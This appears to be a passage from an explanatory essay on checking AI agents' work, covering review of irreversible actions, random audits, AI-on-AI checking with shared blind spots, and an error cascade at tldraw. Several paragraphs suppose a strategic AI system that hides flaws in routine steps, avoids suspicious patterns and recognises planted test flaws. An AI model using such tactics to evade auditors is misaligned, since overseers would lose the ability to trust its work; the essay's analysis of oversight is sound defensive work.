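OpenAI withdrew three mathematical papers the day after it released them. Other mathematicians may have lost some time, but the withdrawal undid most of the damage. An AI agent that deletes the only copy of a file, sends money to a thief or publishes private medical records may do irreversible harm. Auditing a sample of the agent's past actions can reveal the problem and prevent further harm, but too late to help the people already affected.

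People need to check irreversible actions before an AI agent takes them. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and ten of them could do permanent harm. At 15 minutes each, a person can review those ten in two and a half hours, while reviewing all 1,000 would take 250 hours. This only works if somebody correctly identifies the ten. Actions that look harmless one at a time can also be dangerous together, as when an agent copies a password to a file and later makes that file public.

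It's sometimes easier to make an action reversible than to check it. A company can keep backups that an AI agent has no permission to delete, or hold large payments for a day. Some actions can't be reversed. Readers can keep published instructions for exploiting a security flaw, so Anthropic usually waits 30 days after a patch is available before releasing the full technical details.

The comparison with mathematics is also limited because mathematicians usually make mistakes by accident, often in the hardest steps, where referees look. Someone who wants a flaw to go unnoticed would put it in a routine step. Random audits help if the producer can't change its work after learning what the auditors will examine, but checking 50 of 1,000 items still finds a single planted flaw only 5% of the time.

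Pollution audits are a better guide to strategic behaviour because the Gujarat auditors gained by reporting false figures. They reported so many readings just below the limit that the pattern looked suspicious. If they had spread out the false readings, only the independent measurements would have exposed them. An AI system that strategically misled its supervisors might also avoid such an obvious pattern.

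### Will AI checkers end the shortage?

Using AI to check AI is the obvious way to do more checking. In the tests on policy studies described earlier, the best model found almost all the known errors, and the cost of finding them fell quickly. If this holds for real work, people could have AI check every result instead of a sample.

Catalini and colleagues call this an illusion. They argue that an AI checker can share the blind spots of the system it checks. Companies would then record more and more work as verified while its actual quality fell. Their model assumes these shared errors rather than measuring them, but the panels of AI judges discussed earlier did make many of the same mistakes.

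The two possibilities can be hard to tell apart. In the earlier example of 1,000 results with 20 flaws, an AI checker that catches 80% of the flaws leaves four, while one that catches 20% leaves 16. In both cases, all 1,000 results are recorded as checked. A person who audits 50 of the accepted results would find no flaws 81% of the time with the good checker and 44% of the time with the bad one, so a clean audit is weak evidence that the checker works. Planting 30 known flaws is a better test, since the good checker should find about 24 and the bad one about six. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and a strategic system might recognise them as a test.

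Errors can also spread when one AI system uses another's output without checking it. RedMonk describes a case at tldraw, a drawing-software project run by Steve Ruiz. Ruiz had an AI tool write bug descriptions, some of which were wrong. Outside contributors gave them to their own AI tools, which wrote code to fix problems that didn't exist. "My low-effort issues were becoming low-effort pull requests," Ruiz wrote. None of these tools was meant to check the others' work, but each step made the original mistake look more credible.

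AI checkers relieve the shortage of checks most when they produce evidence that people can confirm, such as a counterexample, a formal proof or a file that makes a program crash. If a checker gives only a verdict of "correct", people still have to decide whether to trust it. Even good evidence may only shift the shortage from checking to other work, as it did for the maintainers who had thousands of reported flaws to repair.

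AI could also reduce the supply of human checkers. People usually learn to judge work by doing it, and Catalini and colleagues worry that companies will stop hiring the beginners who would have become experts. They cite a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The study measured employment, and it will take years to see whether fewer people become good at checking. Catalini and colleagues suggest using AI to train people on simulated cases, though they note that a computer can also automate any task it can simulate perfectly.
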